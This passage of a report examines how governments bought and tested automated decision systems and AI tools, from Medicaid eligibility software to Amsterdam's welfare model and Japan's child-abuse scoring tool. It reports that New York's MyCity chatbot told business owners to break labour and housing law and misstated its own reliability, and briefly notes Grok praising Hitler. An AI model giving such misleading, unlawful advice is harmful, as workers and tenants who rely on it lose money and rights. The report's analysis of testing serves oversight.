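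TEDS also applied written rules. In *A.M.C. v. Smith* (2024), a federal judge in the Middle District of Tennessee found that programming and design errors in TEDS had kept TennCare from consistently considering every category in which a person might qualify. For example, some people keep their Medicaid coverage after losing a federal disability payment, but for months TEDS did not reliably load the data that identified them. Employees were supposed to look for that data elsewhere but did not always do so.

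Moving the old records caused other errors. TennCare merged DiJuana Davis's case with another family's because both had the same case number in an older system. Its letters then went to the wrong address, nobody answered them, and TEDS ended coverage for Davis and her five children. She found out three days later when she phoned the call centre, and could not have an operation that TennCare had already approved.

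Fairly simple tests could have caught both problems. Before moving the records, staff could have searched the old system for case numbers that belonged to more than one family. They could also have picked current members from every eligibility category and checked whether TEDS would keep them enrolled. If TennCare ran tests like these, they did not prevent the errors. Before the pandemic, TennCare handled about 100,000 annual renewals a month, so an error in 1 percent of them would have affected about 1,000 people a month.

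At the trial in November 2023, TennCare officials could explain much of what had gone wrong in individual cases, but the people who lost coverage had received much poorer explanations. In every termination letter, TennCare said it had considered the recipient for other kinds of coverage, which the judge found misleading. Letters also cited a 95-page set of regulations as the basis for the decision. TennCare's director, Stephen Smith, attributed the errors to inaccurate data, worker mistakes or other system defects. The court still held TennCare responsible, according to WKMS (2024), a public radio station. Deloitte was not a defendant.

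The plaintiffs failed to prove some of their claims, including that TennCare gave disabled people too little in-person help. They had not asked for damages, and winning did not immediately bring a new procedure. The court ordered the two sides to negotiate with a mediator, according to the Tennessee Justice Center, which helped bring the case. In September 2024 the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Tennessee (2024) clarified that its ruling was not final and could not yet be appealed. TennCare had made one repair much earlier. Since 2020 it has asked the Social Security Administration to confirm that a person's disability payments have stopped before it relies on that information to end their coverage.

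Deloitte's experience elsewhere did not guarantee a reliable system. About 25 states use similar programs from the company, according to WPLN. *Medicaid for Millions in America Hinges on Deloitte-Run Systems Plagued by Errors* (Pradhan and Liss, 2024) describes incorrect notices, paperwork sent to the wrong addresses and systems that froze for hours. A later article, *Errors in Deloitte-Run Medicaid Systems Can Cost Millions* (Liss and Pradhan, 2024), reports that repairs can take years. With a large vendor, a new buyer can at least call more references and ask other states which errors the company has yet to fix.

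### Care formulas in Arkansas and Idaho

In 2016 Arkansas began using an algorithm instead of nurses' judgement to set the hours of home care that disabled people received through Medicaid. The algorithm, which came from an international group of researchers, sorted people into categories with fixed hours, and many lost care although their health had not improved.

In *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017), the state's Supreme Court upheld an order that stopped the agency from using the method on the people who had sued. The court ruled on whether the agency had given the public proper notice of the change, so it did not need to decide whether the hours were right. The litigation also exposed software errors. The Verge reported in 2018 that a vendor had installed a version that failed to account for diabetes, and that the system handled cerebral palsy incorrectly. The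 agency could have found such errors before launch by entering data for invented patients with common conditions and comparing the results with the published method.

Idaho used a formula to set budgets for the care of adults with developmental disabilities. Officials at first refused to reveal how it worked, calling it a trade secret, and released it only after a lawsuit. In *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016), a federal court found the formula so unreliable that it violated due process. The state had built it from a small and flawed set of records and had not kept testing its accuracy. Idaho agreed in a settlement to develop a new method. The state's own health department seems to have created the formula, so this was probably not a purchasing failure.

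### Illinois's child-welfare scores

The Illinois case involved a smaller vendor and became public through journalism instead of a lawsuit. The state's child-welfare agency hired Eckerd, a Florida nonprofit, and its software partner Mindshare to predict which children were at risk of being killed or seriously hurt. Unlike MiDAS, the program looked for patterns in past cases. The agency awarded the work without competitive bids and dropped the program in 2017. In December 2017, the Chicago Tribune reported that the program had given alarmingly high scores to thousands of children but had failed to flag some who died.

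Child deaths are so rare that even a good program would have raised many false alarms, for the same reason that weapon scanners do. The agency could have tested the program on its own closed cases, giving the vendors only the information that caseworkers had at the time and withholding the outcomes. It could then have counted how many of the children who died had high scores, and how many other families caseworkers would have had to visit to reach them. Eckerd had used its approach in Florida, but results from Florida could not show whether it would work with Illinois's records. A competition might have produced other candidates, though Utah held one and still chose Banjo.

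### What established vendors can get wrong

| System | Builder | How it reached a result | What ended or changed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan, MiDAS | FAST and CSG, with the agency | Fixed rules | The agency stopped automatic fraud findings in 2015 and later settled |
| Tennessee, TEDS | Deloitte, with the agency | Fixed rules | A 2024 ruling found the state liable and led to mediation |
| Arkansas home care | Researchers and a software vendor | Fixed categories | Courts blocked it because of the way the state had adopted it |
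| Idaho care budgets | Apparently the state itself | A statistical formula | A 2016 ruling and a settlement |
| Illinois risk scores | Eckerd and Mindshare | Patterns in past cases | The agency dropped it in 2017 |

Michigan and Tennessee bought their systems from FAST and Deloitte, which were not startups and did not run out of money. A responsibility check would probably have approved both vendors, but it would not have revealed that MiDAS treated a failure to respond as dishonesty or that TEDS overlooked some of the ways a person could qualify. Any vendor can deliver poorly tested logic, and an agency of any size can send notices that people cannot understand or leave them to discover an error after the appeal deadline. These failures can also occur without machine learning. Staff could read the rules in MiDAS line by line, so a legal definition of "high-impact" AI that covered only systems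 that learn from data would have excluded it.

But these cases cannot show that large vendors are worse. States tend to hire large companies for their biggest benefits systems, which can harm enough people to prompt a class action. Lawyers also have little reason to spend years suing a startup that has no money left. A fair comparison would also need a count of purchases from each kind of company, which nobody has.

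Startups carry some risks that Deloitte does not, as AllHere's thin sales record and collapse showed. But buying an unbuilt product is a risk with established companies too. TEDS did not exist when Tennessee began looking for a vendor, and it launched years late. Deloitte survived the delay and remained to repair the system for as long as the state kept paying. A startup with a year's cash might not have lasted until the launch.

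A startup calls for extra questions about its cash and who could run the product without the company, but the agency should still test the product. If it chooses an established vendor, it can spend less time on the company's accounts and should use the time saved to run real cases through the software and read the letters it will send.

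## Tests before launch: what they caught and what was never tested

The result of testing software on real cases depends on who picks the cases and what counts as the right answer. A tool can do well on old cases and badly on current ones. It can also be accurate without changing what staff decide.

### Four ways to test, and the demonstration

The cheapest test is to run past cases through the tool and compare its results with the known outcomes. Illinois could have done this with its child-welfare scores. The test takes weeks and puts nobody at risk. Its main weakness is that agencies only know the outcomes of cases that someone investigated. If a welfare office approved an application without investigating it, the office doesn't know whether the application was honest, so it can't tell whether a tool was right to pass it.

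An agency can also have the tool score each new case as it arrives, without showing the scores to the staff deciding the case. This shows how the tool performs on current data, including the kinds of blank fields and misspelt names that someone may have cleaned up in archived records. It can't show how staff would respond to the scores.

A pilot shows how much work the tool creates in real use and how often staff overrule it, but its mistakes can already harm members of the public. If everyone in the pilot uses the tool, the agency can compare the results only with those from other offices or earlier months, which may have had different cases.

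A randomised trial deals with that problem by using a lottery to decide which cases or offices get the tool. The two groups should then be alike on average, so if their results differ by more than chance would explain, the tool is probably the reason. Of the four designs, this one gives the best evidence on whether the agency does better with the product than without it. It also needs the most cases, and managers have to stick to the lottery.

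A vendor's demonstration lets an agency see the screens and ask questions, but it doesn't measure how often the software makes mistakes, because the vendor chooses the cases and can rehearse until the software gets them right. The agency learns no more about the error rate from a hundred flawless examples picked this way than from ten.

### Japan's test on 100 old cases

Child guidance centres in Japan decide whether to temporarily remove a child from a home where they suspect abuse. *A look back at media coverage of AI for child abuse assessment* (Kishimoto and Kudo, 2025) reports that from fiscal year 2021 the national government spent about ¥1 billion (roughly $7 million) on an AI tool to help with these decisions. The tool learned from about 5,000 abuse records. Staff filled in 91 items, such as whether the child had injuries, and the tool gave scores from 0 to 100 for the need to remove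 the child and the risk of further abuse.

The prototype was nearly complete by March 2024, but the Children and Families Agency wanted a test before releasing it nationally. Ten local governments supplied 100 past cases that September and October. Staff acted out the emergency meeting at which they would use the tool and agreed on each entry, using only what the centre had known at the time. Senior staff then judged whether the scores fitted the cases.

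They found the removal score reasonable in 37 cases, too low in 41 and too high in 13. In another eight, the tool gave a range too wide to use, and in one they could not judge the score. They found the score for further abuse reasonable in 49 cases. These figures come from the report on the test, Nomura Research Institute's *児童相談所業務におけるデジタル技術の利活用の在り方に関する調査研究事業* (2025). News coverage, including Sakamaki's *Japan postpones deploying AI tool to detect child abuse* (2025), described the tool as wrong in about 60 percent of cases.

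"Wrong" here means the score did not match the opinion of experienced staff, who knew what their own centre had decided. The staff may sometimes have been mistaken, and nobody can know what would have happened to a child if the centre had decided differently. But some faults are clear regardless of anyone's opinion. The form had no suitable place to record that a child was afraid of a parent, or that grandparents could take the child in. A light scratch and a set of old and new bruises could be recorded with the same tick.

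Nomura Research Institute concluded that more training data or a better algorithm was unlikely to make the tool accurate enough, because the form left out information the tool needed. Staff could therefore have found much of the problem before anyone trained a model. In a few days, they could have gone through a few dozen closed files and checked whether the draft form had a box for the facts that had decided each case.

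The agency postponed the release and turned to a less dangerous use of AI, transcribing and summarising interviews. Kishimoto and Kudo point out in the agency's defence that design work began before ChatGPT existed, when software was much worse at using free text.

### How many cases are enough

With 60 errors in 100 cases, the standard error is the square root of 0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 100, or about 4.9 percentage points. The true error rate is probably within two standard errors, or between about 50 and 70 percent. This range assumes a random sample, but the Japanese centres chose cases to cover different kinds of abuse and decisions. Still, the agency did not need a bigger test, because the tool would be unusable even if it were wrong only half the time.

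Showing that a tool is good takes many more cases than showing that it is bad. A tool with a true error rate of *p* has a (1 − *p*)^100 chance of making no errors in 100 cases, and that chance falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 3 percent. By what statisticians call the "rule of three," a tool that makes no errors in *n* cases could still have a true error rate as high as 3 ÷ *n*. At an agency that decides 10,000 cases a year, a 3 percent error rate would mean 300 wrong decisions.

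The table gives the number of cases an agency needs to rule out a given error rate with 95 percent confidence.

| Error rate to rule out | Cases needed if there are no errors | Cases needed if there is one error |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | About 4,740 |

Before testing starts, the agency should fix the number of cases and the number of errors it will allow. If it keeps adding cases until the result looks good, the confidence figure no longer holds. It should also avoid a test so strict that good products fail. A tool with a true error rate of 0.5 percent, half the 1 percent limit, has only a 22 percent chance of getting through 299 cases without an error. A longer test that allows a few errors is fairer to the vendor. Agencies face the same choice when they write an acceptance test into a contract.

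These numbers apply separately to each group the agency wants to protect. A chatbot that answers 299 questions correctly in English may still fail often in Spanish. No number of cases can prove that a tool never makes a particular mistake. One of Japan's conditions for release was that the tool should not give a high-risk case a low score. Even if it had met that condition in all 100 cases, it might still have failed up to 3 percent of the time in use.

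### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tested one tool, Smart Check, in several of these ways. It was supposed to pick out welfare applications that deserved an investigation, which caseworkers did by reading the applications. City officials hoped to investigate fewer people and find mistakes in a larger share of the applications they investigated. They projected savings of €2.4 million a year, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The model learned from 3,400 past investigations and scored applicants on 15 characteristics, such as their assets and earlier benefit claims. The designers left out gender, nationality and age.

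The city first ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators re-examined the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with a Western one, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. The city also measured its caseworkers' bias and found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. Without that measurement, officials might have assumed that the existing process was neutral.

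How unfair the model looked also depended on the measure. In one set of results, the original version flagged about 53 of every 100 non-Dutch applicants, 18 of them wrongly, and 35 of every 100 Dutch applicants, 14 of them wrongly. Non-Dutch applicants therefore faced more needless investigations, but a flag was more likely to be wrong if the applicant was Dutch (40 percent against 33 percent). The city chose to even out the share of each group's applicants who were wrongly flagged, because needless investigations harm people. An agency that leaves this choice until after the test can pick whichever measure makes its tool look best.

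The data team then adjusted the weight of Western and non-Western cases in the training data until the gap nearly disappeared. From June to August 2023 the model screened every new application, this time with real consequences. It was now biased in the opposite direction, with women 22 percent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch nationals more likely than other applicants. The city also investigated more people but was hardly more likely to find a mistake. It shelved the project that November.

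Part of the trouble came from the training cases, more than half of which had deserved investigation, while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7 percent of people. Lighthouse Reports thinks the city could easily have reduced the excess flags by raising the score that triggered an investigation, but finds the reversed bias harder to explain. The pilot couldn't settle the question because the model had completely replaced the caseworkers, so there were no current human decisions to compare with the model's.

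Randomly assigning half the applications to caseworkers would have provided the comparison, but the test might have had to run for longer than three months. The city would have needed about 390 investigations in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an improvement from 45 to 55 percent in the share that found a mistake.

In March 2022 the Participation Council, a committee of benefits recipients and advocates, told the city to stop the experiment because it affected people's fundamental rights. The council wrote that only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent, so using an algorithm on everyone was "disproportionate". This was the most basic objection, and no accuracy test could have answered it. The city went ahead, but stated in the Dutch Algorithm Register that it would decide after the pilot whether the new method was better for residents. It dropped the tool when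 the results were poor.

Amsterdam and the Japanese government were developing their own tools, so their testers could examine the inputs and ask for changes. A startup's customer may not have that access unless it negotiates for it.

### New York's MyCity chatbot

New York City launched its MyCity chatbot in September 2023 to help business owners find and understand city rules. City staff and outside contractors built it on Microsoft's cloud AI service. In March 2024, The Markup and THE CITY reported that the chatbot answered plain questions with unlawful advice. According to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024), it said that employers could take workers' tips, that shops could refuse cash, and that landlords could turn away tenants who paid with housing vouchers.

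The city did some testing before launch. Its technology chief, Matthew Fraser, told a council hearing in September 2024 that there had been "a substantial amount of in house testing". The city had also done "sentiment testing", in which members of the public tried the chatbot and gave their opinions of its look and feel. The website citymeetings.nyc, which covers the city's public meetings, published a transcript of the exchange as *Future updates and expansion of MyCity's chatbot capabilities* (2024). When asked what the testing had found, Fraser cited positive feedback and business owners' testimonials but gave no accuracy rate. Users are poor judges of the chatbot's accuracy, since someone who already knew the rule on tips would have little reason to ask about it.

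Fraser also described the chatbot as a "first phase" of testing whether AI could handle simple requests for information, according to citymeetings.nyc (2024). The public was therefore taking part in the test. citymeetings.nyc's *Launch and features of the MyCity business portal* (2024) reports that more than 19,000 people had asked the chatbot questions by then.

A small accuracy test would probably have been enough to delay the launch. If a chatbot gets one question in ten wrong, 30 questions have a 96 percent chance of exposing at least one error. Staff who enforce labour and housing law could have written 30 questions with settled answers in an afternoon, then asked the chatbot each one several times in different words. Route Fifty (2026) advises cities to include difficult questions as well as ones about opening hours. It found that Atlanta's chatbot answered questions about police accountability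 with court forms for changing an address.

The chatbot stayed online because city leaders expected it to improve. Mayor Eric Adams promised to fix the problems, and his chief adviser compared them to early errors in MapQuest, an online map service. The city added a warning not to treat the answers as legal or professional advice, but when The Markup asked the chatbot whether it could be used for professional business advice, it answered yes. Julia Stoyanovich, a professor at New York University, called the decision to keep it running "reckless and irresponsible", according to NYU Tandon's *NYC's AI chatbot was caught telling businesses to break the law*.

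Fraser later made a better argument for keeping the chatbot. He said the city had checked every time users asked the questions in the news reports and had found few other bad answers. The city had also replaced the original language model, GPT-3.5, with GPT-4 in the summer of 2024, according to citymeetings.nyc's *Development process and upgrades of MyCity chatbot* (2024). He had a point, since reporters look for questions that expose faults, so their results don't measure how often the chatbot was wrong. But even rare errors matter when they lead employers to take money from workers.

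The city eventually claimed an accuracy rate above 95 percent. Auditors recalculated it for August 2025 using all user questions and got between 84.8 and 92.7 percent, according to the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025). At those rates, 80 to 170 of the roughly 1,100 questions users asked each month that summer would not have received an answer that the city itself counted as accurate. The auditors also asked the same question about business rubbish twice, and got a refusal the first time and a detailed answer the second. Of the 70 users who rated an answer in July and August, 50 gave a thumbs down, though dissatisfied people may be more likely to vote.

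Zohran Mamdani, who succeeded Adams as mayor in January 2026, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and listed it among his budget savings. He put its cost at about $500,000, close to the nearly $600,000 the city had reportedly spent building its foundations. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reports that by 4 February the city had taken the chatbot down and posted a notice that the "beta test has ended".

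### Federal testing of Grok

One central test can serve many buyers. The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchases for US federal agencies, tests AI models with sets of questions before approving them. In 2025 these models included Grok, a chatbot from xAI, then a two-year-old company. Grok had recently praised Hitler (Mathews, 2025). According to FedScoop, a GSA official said the agency would evaluate Grok 3 and Grok 4 together, then take the results to its safety board.

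That September, GSA announced that agencies could buy Grok 4 for 42 cents each until March 2027. FedScoop wrote that the agreement followed reported delays after controversies at the company. According to Datamation, a GSA official said the agency had tried to find the root cause of Grok's safety problems. Officials therefore knew about the problems, but this doesn't show that testers advised against the purchase. A 42-cent purchase is too small to trigger any review based on cost, so an agency relying on GSA's approval should ask what the test questions covered and what score counted as a pass.

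### Where pilots mislead

Vendors often help to run pilots. GSA's agreement with xAI, for example, includes engineers to help agencies set up the software (GSA, 2025). Such help is welcome, but a pilot that depends on it can't show how the product performs once the engineers leave. A startup may also be unable to give fifty customers as much attention as it gave its first few.

The sites may also be easier than average, because willing offices tend to have spare time and staff who like the idea. Agencies can make this worse by publicising the best result. Mie Prefecture in Japan tried a different child-abuse tool at two offices from July 2019, and the startup AiCAN then supplied it across the prefecture. The prefecture announced that the tool had cut the initial response time from about 26 hours to 10, but that figure came from a "best practice" case.

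The trial should also have checked whether staff saw the score before they decided. That would have revealed a problem that later came to light in Mie. A four-year-old girl died there in 2023, more than a year after staff had decided not to remove her from home. News reports blamed the tool, which had given a figure of 39 percent. Kishimoto and Kudo explain that the figure was the share of similar past cases in which staff had removed the child, and that it appeared the day after the decision. An inquiry found that staff had made almost no use of the AI analysis, which normally arrived too late, although AiCAN says its system displays results immediately.

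Pilots also seldom have a stopping rule, which states in advance which results will end the project. New York's month-long trial of subway weapon scanners produced a count of false alerts, but police did not announce how many would be too many. Without such a limit, officials can treat each bad result as something to fix. A co-founder of Nuvalence, which worked on the MyCity chatbot, recalled that the question in every meeting with city officials was "How do we get to yes?" Two years after the launch, the city still had no plans to move the chatbot out of beta testing.

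Kishimoto and Kudo want agencies to set the criteria for continuing or stopping a project before it begins. They argue that weak projects continue because cancelling one can badly damage a Japanese official's career. A written rule would give that official some protection. For a city chatbot, the rule could require staff to switch the service off if it gets more than three of 773 prepared questions wrong. Three is the most errors that would still rule out a 1 percent error rate. The rule could also require a shutdown if even one answer tells someone to break the law.

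## What vendors disclose and what buyers say happens: documents, interviews and surveys

An agency that doesn't test a product has to rely largely on what the vendor tells it. Researchers have recently measured how much vendors disclose by scoring the forms they fill in, and have asked officials what they do with the answers.

### What vendors write on the AI FactSheet

The GovAI Coalition, a group of US state and local governments, formed in 2023 to share tools for managing AI and has grown to more than 600 public bodies. Its AI FactSheet is a form with 23 open questions about a product's purpose, training data, performance and oversight. The coalition keeps completed forms in a searchable public registry. In practice, a vendor has to submit a completed form before it can join. The coalition mainly checks that the form is complete, so each government has to judge the answers for itself.

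Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure or Marketing?*, examined 39 forms that vendors had submitted by October 2025. Two researchers independently scored the answers from 1 (little or no relevant information) to 3 (substantive disclosure), using a rubric from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a nonprofit, and then settled their disagreements.

Vendors did best at describing what their products were for, with 16 of the 39 forms getting the top score. On training data, 22 forms got the lowest score, 10 the middle and 7 the highest. Twenty-one forms reported no performance results, though 18 of them mentioned a measure, such as accuracy, without giving a number. None of the vendors that reported results had used a public test set, so a buyer could not compare their products on the same cases.

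The researchers' examples show how little it took to get a 2.

| Score | Answer about training data | Answer about performance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A maker of object-detection software had collected its data "with proprietary methods" | A chatbot company claimed "high accuracy based on internal validation tests" |
| 2 | A chatbot company used web pages that its government customers had published | A chatbot company put its share of correct, relevant answers at 79.5 percent, against a target of 90 percent, without explaining the test |
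| 3 | A writing-aid company used a random sample of text from free personal accounts, after removing identifying details | No form reached this score |

The company that published 79.5 percent disclosed that about one answer in five fell short. A buyer comparing the two chatbots might well prefer the one described as having "high accuracy", though it could be worse. Candid vendors are at a disadvantage on a public form as long as there is no penalty for vague answers.

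Even a number can be nearly useless without the details of the test. One vendor reported "90% response accuracy based on internal testing". If it got 9 out of 10 questions right, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 56 percent to almost 100 percent. If it got 900 out of 1,000 right, the range would be about 88 to 92 percent, provided the questions resembled the ones the agency's users would ask. Another vendor answered the performance question with a "70 to 90 percent reduction in report-writing time", which is useful to a buyer but doesn't show whether the reports were correct.

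The scores measure how much vendors disclosed, not whether the disclosures were true. A detailed but false description of training data could have received a 3.

### Why vendors hold back

Kuehnert and colleagues also interviewed nine people from vendors and ten public officials. Eight of the nine vendor interviewees worked for companies with 50 employees or fewer. Those companies weren't necessarily new, but the interviewees' worries are probably similar to those of people at startups.

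Vendors worried that competitors would read their answers. They expected anything they wrote to a government to become public, either in the coalition's registry or through a freedom of information request. "Everything's FOIAed," said one, who feared the information "could get right into your competitor's hands". Another would not describe the company's methods because "that's our edge". Vendors also worried about legal risk, and small ones often had no lawyers to tell them what was safe to publish.

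Some vendors couldn't answer because they had built their product on another company's model, such as GPT-4, and didn't know what data had gone into that model. Others saw the form mainly as advertising, since the registry might be the first place a customer came across their product. One vendor wanted to "maximize the eyeballs" on it.

These reasons explain some gaps better than others. A company that builds on GPT-4 can't describe that model's training data, but it can test its own chatbot. It could publish that the chatbot answered 270 of 300 questions correctly without revealing how the chatbot works. A fear of looking worse than rivals, or of having to defend the figure later, better explains missing results. Some companies may never have run a test. A blank answer looks the same in each case, so an official should ask whether the company ran a test before asking why the result is missing.

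Some buyers also did not press for technical detail. A city finance specialist who spoke to the researchers did not care about the programming, only "how does it solve the problem?" That is a sensible question, but a vendor needs test results to answer it properly. Agencies often relied instead on certifications such as SOC 2. For SOC 2, an outside auditor examines a company's controls over security and similar matters, so a company can pass even if its chatbot gives wrong answers.

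### Using the form to start a conversation

The researchers conclude that the FactSheet works better as the start of a conversation than as an assessment. They argue that vendors will always answer a voluntary, public form cautiously, but will say more once they trust the buyer. A city privacy specialist described a vendor whose answers were imperfect but honest because it "felt safe in the relationship" and knew the form "wasn't a 'gotcha'".

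On this view, a vague answer is still useful because the official can use it to decide what to ask next. One vendor wrote that it managed bias "by a mandatory human review process". An official could ask who does the reviews, how long they spend on each case and how often they overrule the software. If the reviewers almost never overrule it, they may be approving its results without checking them.

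The uneven scores support this argument, since vendors wrote most freely about what their products were for, which is the safest thing to publish. But the study did not follow purchases to see whether later conversations produced better information. Good relations can also make it harder for an agency to walk away from a deal. AllHere's saleswoman had known the Los Angeles superintendent for years, and no public evidence suggests that this gave the district a clearer view of the company's finances. The researchers recommend adding audits, pilots and system tests rather than relying on conversation alone, and they advise the coalition not to base a quality certificate only on the forms.

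More specific questions might also help. The form could have separate boxes for the number of test cases, who chose them, how many the product got wrong and the date of the test. A vendor could still leave the boxes empty, but it could no longer just write "high accuracy". Kuehnert and colleagues propose research on whether such precise requirements get better answers than open questions.

All the vendors in the study had chosen to join a transparency scheme, and companies outside it may disclose less. But a vendor might also give a buyer test results in confidence that it would never put in a public registry. The share of vendors with no results to give may therefore differ from the 54 percent of forms (21 of 39) that had none. The researchers also attended the coalition's meetings and worked with its leaders, which gave them access to people who rarely talk to academics but may have made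 them more sympathetic to the form.

### What officials in seven cities could find out

The seven-city study by Johnson and colleagues covers the buyer's side through 19 interviews held between December 2023 and June 2024, when most of the cities were only starting to adapt their purchasing to AI. Some cities had added FactSheet questions to their RFPs or borrowed language from the coalition's contract addendum. But most AI reaches cities without formal bidding, and often without a negotiated contract, so these changes don't apply to much of it.

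Three of the seven cities had therefore set up a separate AI review, which staff were supposed to request regardless of price. The review works only if the reviewers hear about the product. In one city, every technology purchase went through a single online system, and an IT analyst was "pretty confident" of catching any AI that came through it. In another, departments could buy cheap software without telling anyone, and the IT leader often found out afterwards.

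When reviewers did ask questions, many vendors refused to answer. Some would not say whether they would train their models on the city's data, or whether their own training data included copyrighted material. Others would not break down their accuracy figures by demographic group. A city could treat a refusal before signing as a warning. After signing, it had fewer options when vendors refused to hand over data they had collected on residents or to let the city opt out of new AI features. One city stopped paying for Zoom because of its AI notetaker, but several employees couldn't turn off AI features in software their cities depended on.

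By contrast, a company selling autonomous drones explained where its technology was inaccurate, and the city wrote its rules to keep the drones out of those places. This is the study's clearest example of disclosure changing how a city used a product.

Officials who got figures often couldn't interpret them. A privacy manager in a large city, given the pseudonym Jennifer, said her department asked vendors for measures such as R-squared but did not know what value was good enough. R-squared is the share of the variation in an outcome that a model's predictions account for. It is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a model that does no better than always guessing the average. The acceptable value depends on the use. An R-squared of 0.6 might be fine for planning how many snow ploughs to send out but unacceptable for setting one person's hours of home care.

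Jennifer and others wanted someone to set thresholds. A general threshold would be hard to write, but a city can compare a product with the simplest alternative. If 95 percent of permit applications are complete, software that labels every application complete will be 95 percent accurate but never find a missing document. The vendor should have to show how many of the incomplete applications its product finds, compared with the number clerks already find.

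### The reviewer who could say no

The chief data and analytics officer of a medium-sized city, identified by the pseudonym Rebecca, asked a vendor for basic information about its model's performance. The vendor replied that the information was "proprietary". Her city council had adopted a policy requiring an AI review. That answer was not acceptable under the policy, and she turned the product down.

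Nobody knows how well the tool would have worked, so the city may have missed a good one. But the city could not judge the tool without the figure the vendor withheld, and a vendor that wants the sale can always supply the figure later. Reviewers in other cities met similar refusals but had no power over the final decision, and many of those purchases went ahead. Johnson and colleagues therefore recommend giving AI reviewers explicit authority to reject a product.

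There was less agreement about who should check a product once it is in use. Four of the 19 employees had evaluated systems themselves, while seven thought the vendor should do it. Relying on the vendor is understandable, since cities are short of staff and the vendor knows the system best, but the vendor also has the most to lose from a bad result. The maker of one department's gunshot detector provided neither performance data nor advice on how to measure performance, so the department had to invent its own measures.

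The sample leans towards places with more resources than most. The researchers began with people they knew in four cities, who introduced them to contacts in three more. Ten of the 19 employees worked in cities with over 500,000 residents, and three in cities with under 200,000. Smaller governments may have fewer people to question a vendor, though they may also buy less AI. The study included no vendors, who might have given other reasons for the refusals.

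### San Diego's grading tool

In the summer of 2023, San Diego's school board approved a contract with the textbook publisher Houghton Mifflin. The contract included Writable, a tool that uses ChatGPT to suggest grades and comments for students' writing. About a year later, board members learned from a reporter that they had bought an AI tool.

The contract was worth about $83,000, according to Voice of San Diego (2024), a local news site that found it among the board's papers. That price also covered an online version of the high school English curriculum and dozens of training sessions over three years, and it's not clear how much was for Writable. The contract was on the consent agenda, a list of routine items that a board passes together without discussion. The board unanimously approved it and more than 70 other items in one vote.

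Shana Hazan, the board's president, said she read every item on every consent agenda, but Writable appeared only once in the documents and AI did not appear at all. If the board had known about the AI, she said, "we would have had a conversation about it". Another member, Richard Barrera, was not confident he would have voted for the contract.

The price was also hard for outsiders to find. Writable and the district declined to give it to the news organisation CalMatters over roughly a month of calls and emails, according to KQED's *California Teachers Utilize AI for Paper Grading But Who Evaluates the AI*. PACE's *California Teachers Are Using AI to Grade Papers* reports that California's education department doesn't know which schools use AI or what they pay for it.

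San Diego's district had no AI policy when the board voted, and in 2024 it could not produce a full list of the AI products its schools used. A spokesperson told Voice of San Diego that at least eight programs included AI, but that their makers had added the AI features, or begun to market them as AI, only within the past year. If the same was true of Writable, even someone who read the 2023 contract carefully might have missed the AI features. The district would have needed either to require vendors to report new AI features or to ask about its existing software every year.

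The district promised to tell board members more about future contracts, according to The Markup's *California’s Two Biggest School Districts Botched AI deals*. Adding a line to each agenda item stating whether any product in the contract uses AI would take almost no effort and would have started the conversation Hazan wanted. That line would not have shown whether Writable graded fairly. Jen Roberts, an English teacher who used it, said it occasionally got grades wrong. She also said it made her students better writers because it saved her time, which let her set more assignments.

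The district could have tested the software on 100 old essays by having two teachers grade each one without seeing the other's mark or the software's. If the software's grades differed from a teacher's no more often than the two teachers' grades differed from each other, and it did not mark down particular groups of students, the district would have had some reason to trust it. No such comparison is public, so the San Diego case clearly shows a failure of oversight, but not necessarily a bad product.

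Houghton Mifflin was an established publisher, so checking its finances would not have helped. Alix Gallagher of Stanford University told The Markup that other boards had very probably bought AI the same way, because companies were building it into so many existing products. KPBS's *How a San Diego English teacher is using AI in her classroom* (2026) reports that by May 2026 nearly 1,200 people had signed a parents' petition to limit screen time in San Diego's classrooms, and that the parents' proposed resolution would bar students from using generative AI.

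San Francisco's schools nearly repeated the episode with a much larger deal. On 22 January 2026, a district official signed an agreement with OpenAI to give up to 12,000 people a version of ChatGPT, starting on 2 February. San Francisco Public Press' *School District Approves OpenAI Contract Bypassing Board and Raising Student Privacy Concerns* reported that the agreement was on the consent agenda for a later board meeting, with the price blacked out. The district then removed the item and said the deal would cost it nothing. In 2024, San Bernardino's school district had agreed to pay OpenAI $19 per user per month. At that rate, San Francisco's 12,000 licences would cost about $2.7 million a year, but a review based on price would treat them as free.

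The San Francisco district said the agreement would set clear limits on the use of data. Its terms barred OpenAI from selling student data or training models on it, but did not specify whether students could use the tool at all. A board would need to know that before judging the risk.

### Interviews beyond the seven cities

The Governance Lab, a research group, found a problem earlier in the buying process. For *A Snapshot of Artificial Intelligence Procurement Challenges*, Autio, Cummings and colleagues (2023) interviewed 11 state and federal officials in early 2022 and then discussed a draft with 25 more in two workshops. Eight of the 11 said that one of the biggest difficulties was that the AI did not fit the problem well, because the agency had not defined the problem well. Staff often listed the features they wanted instead, and often took the list from vendors' descriptions. An RFP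 written that way will favour the vendor whose brochure the staff read, and scoring the bids cannot correct for that later.

A former employee of the General Services Administration told the researchers that nine times out of ten, offices lacked the data and tools to evaluate AI. That is one person's estimate, but it fits what Jennifer said about R-squared. Most of the 11 interviewees knew a good deal about technology, so other officials may find evaluation even harder. The interviews took place before the release of ChatGPT, when few employees could start using a powerful AI tool without asking anyone. Google Cloud, which sells AI to governments, paid for the study. The finding about poorly defined problems doesn't obviously help a seller, but the study's emphasis on removing obstacles to purchases could, so the funding matters more there.

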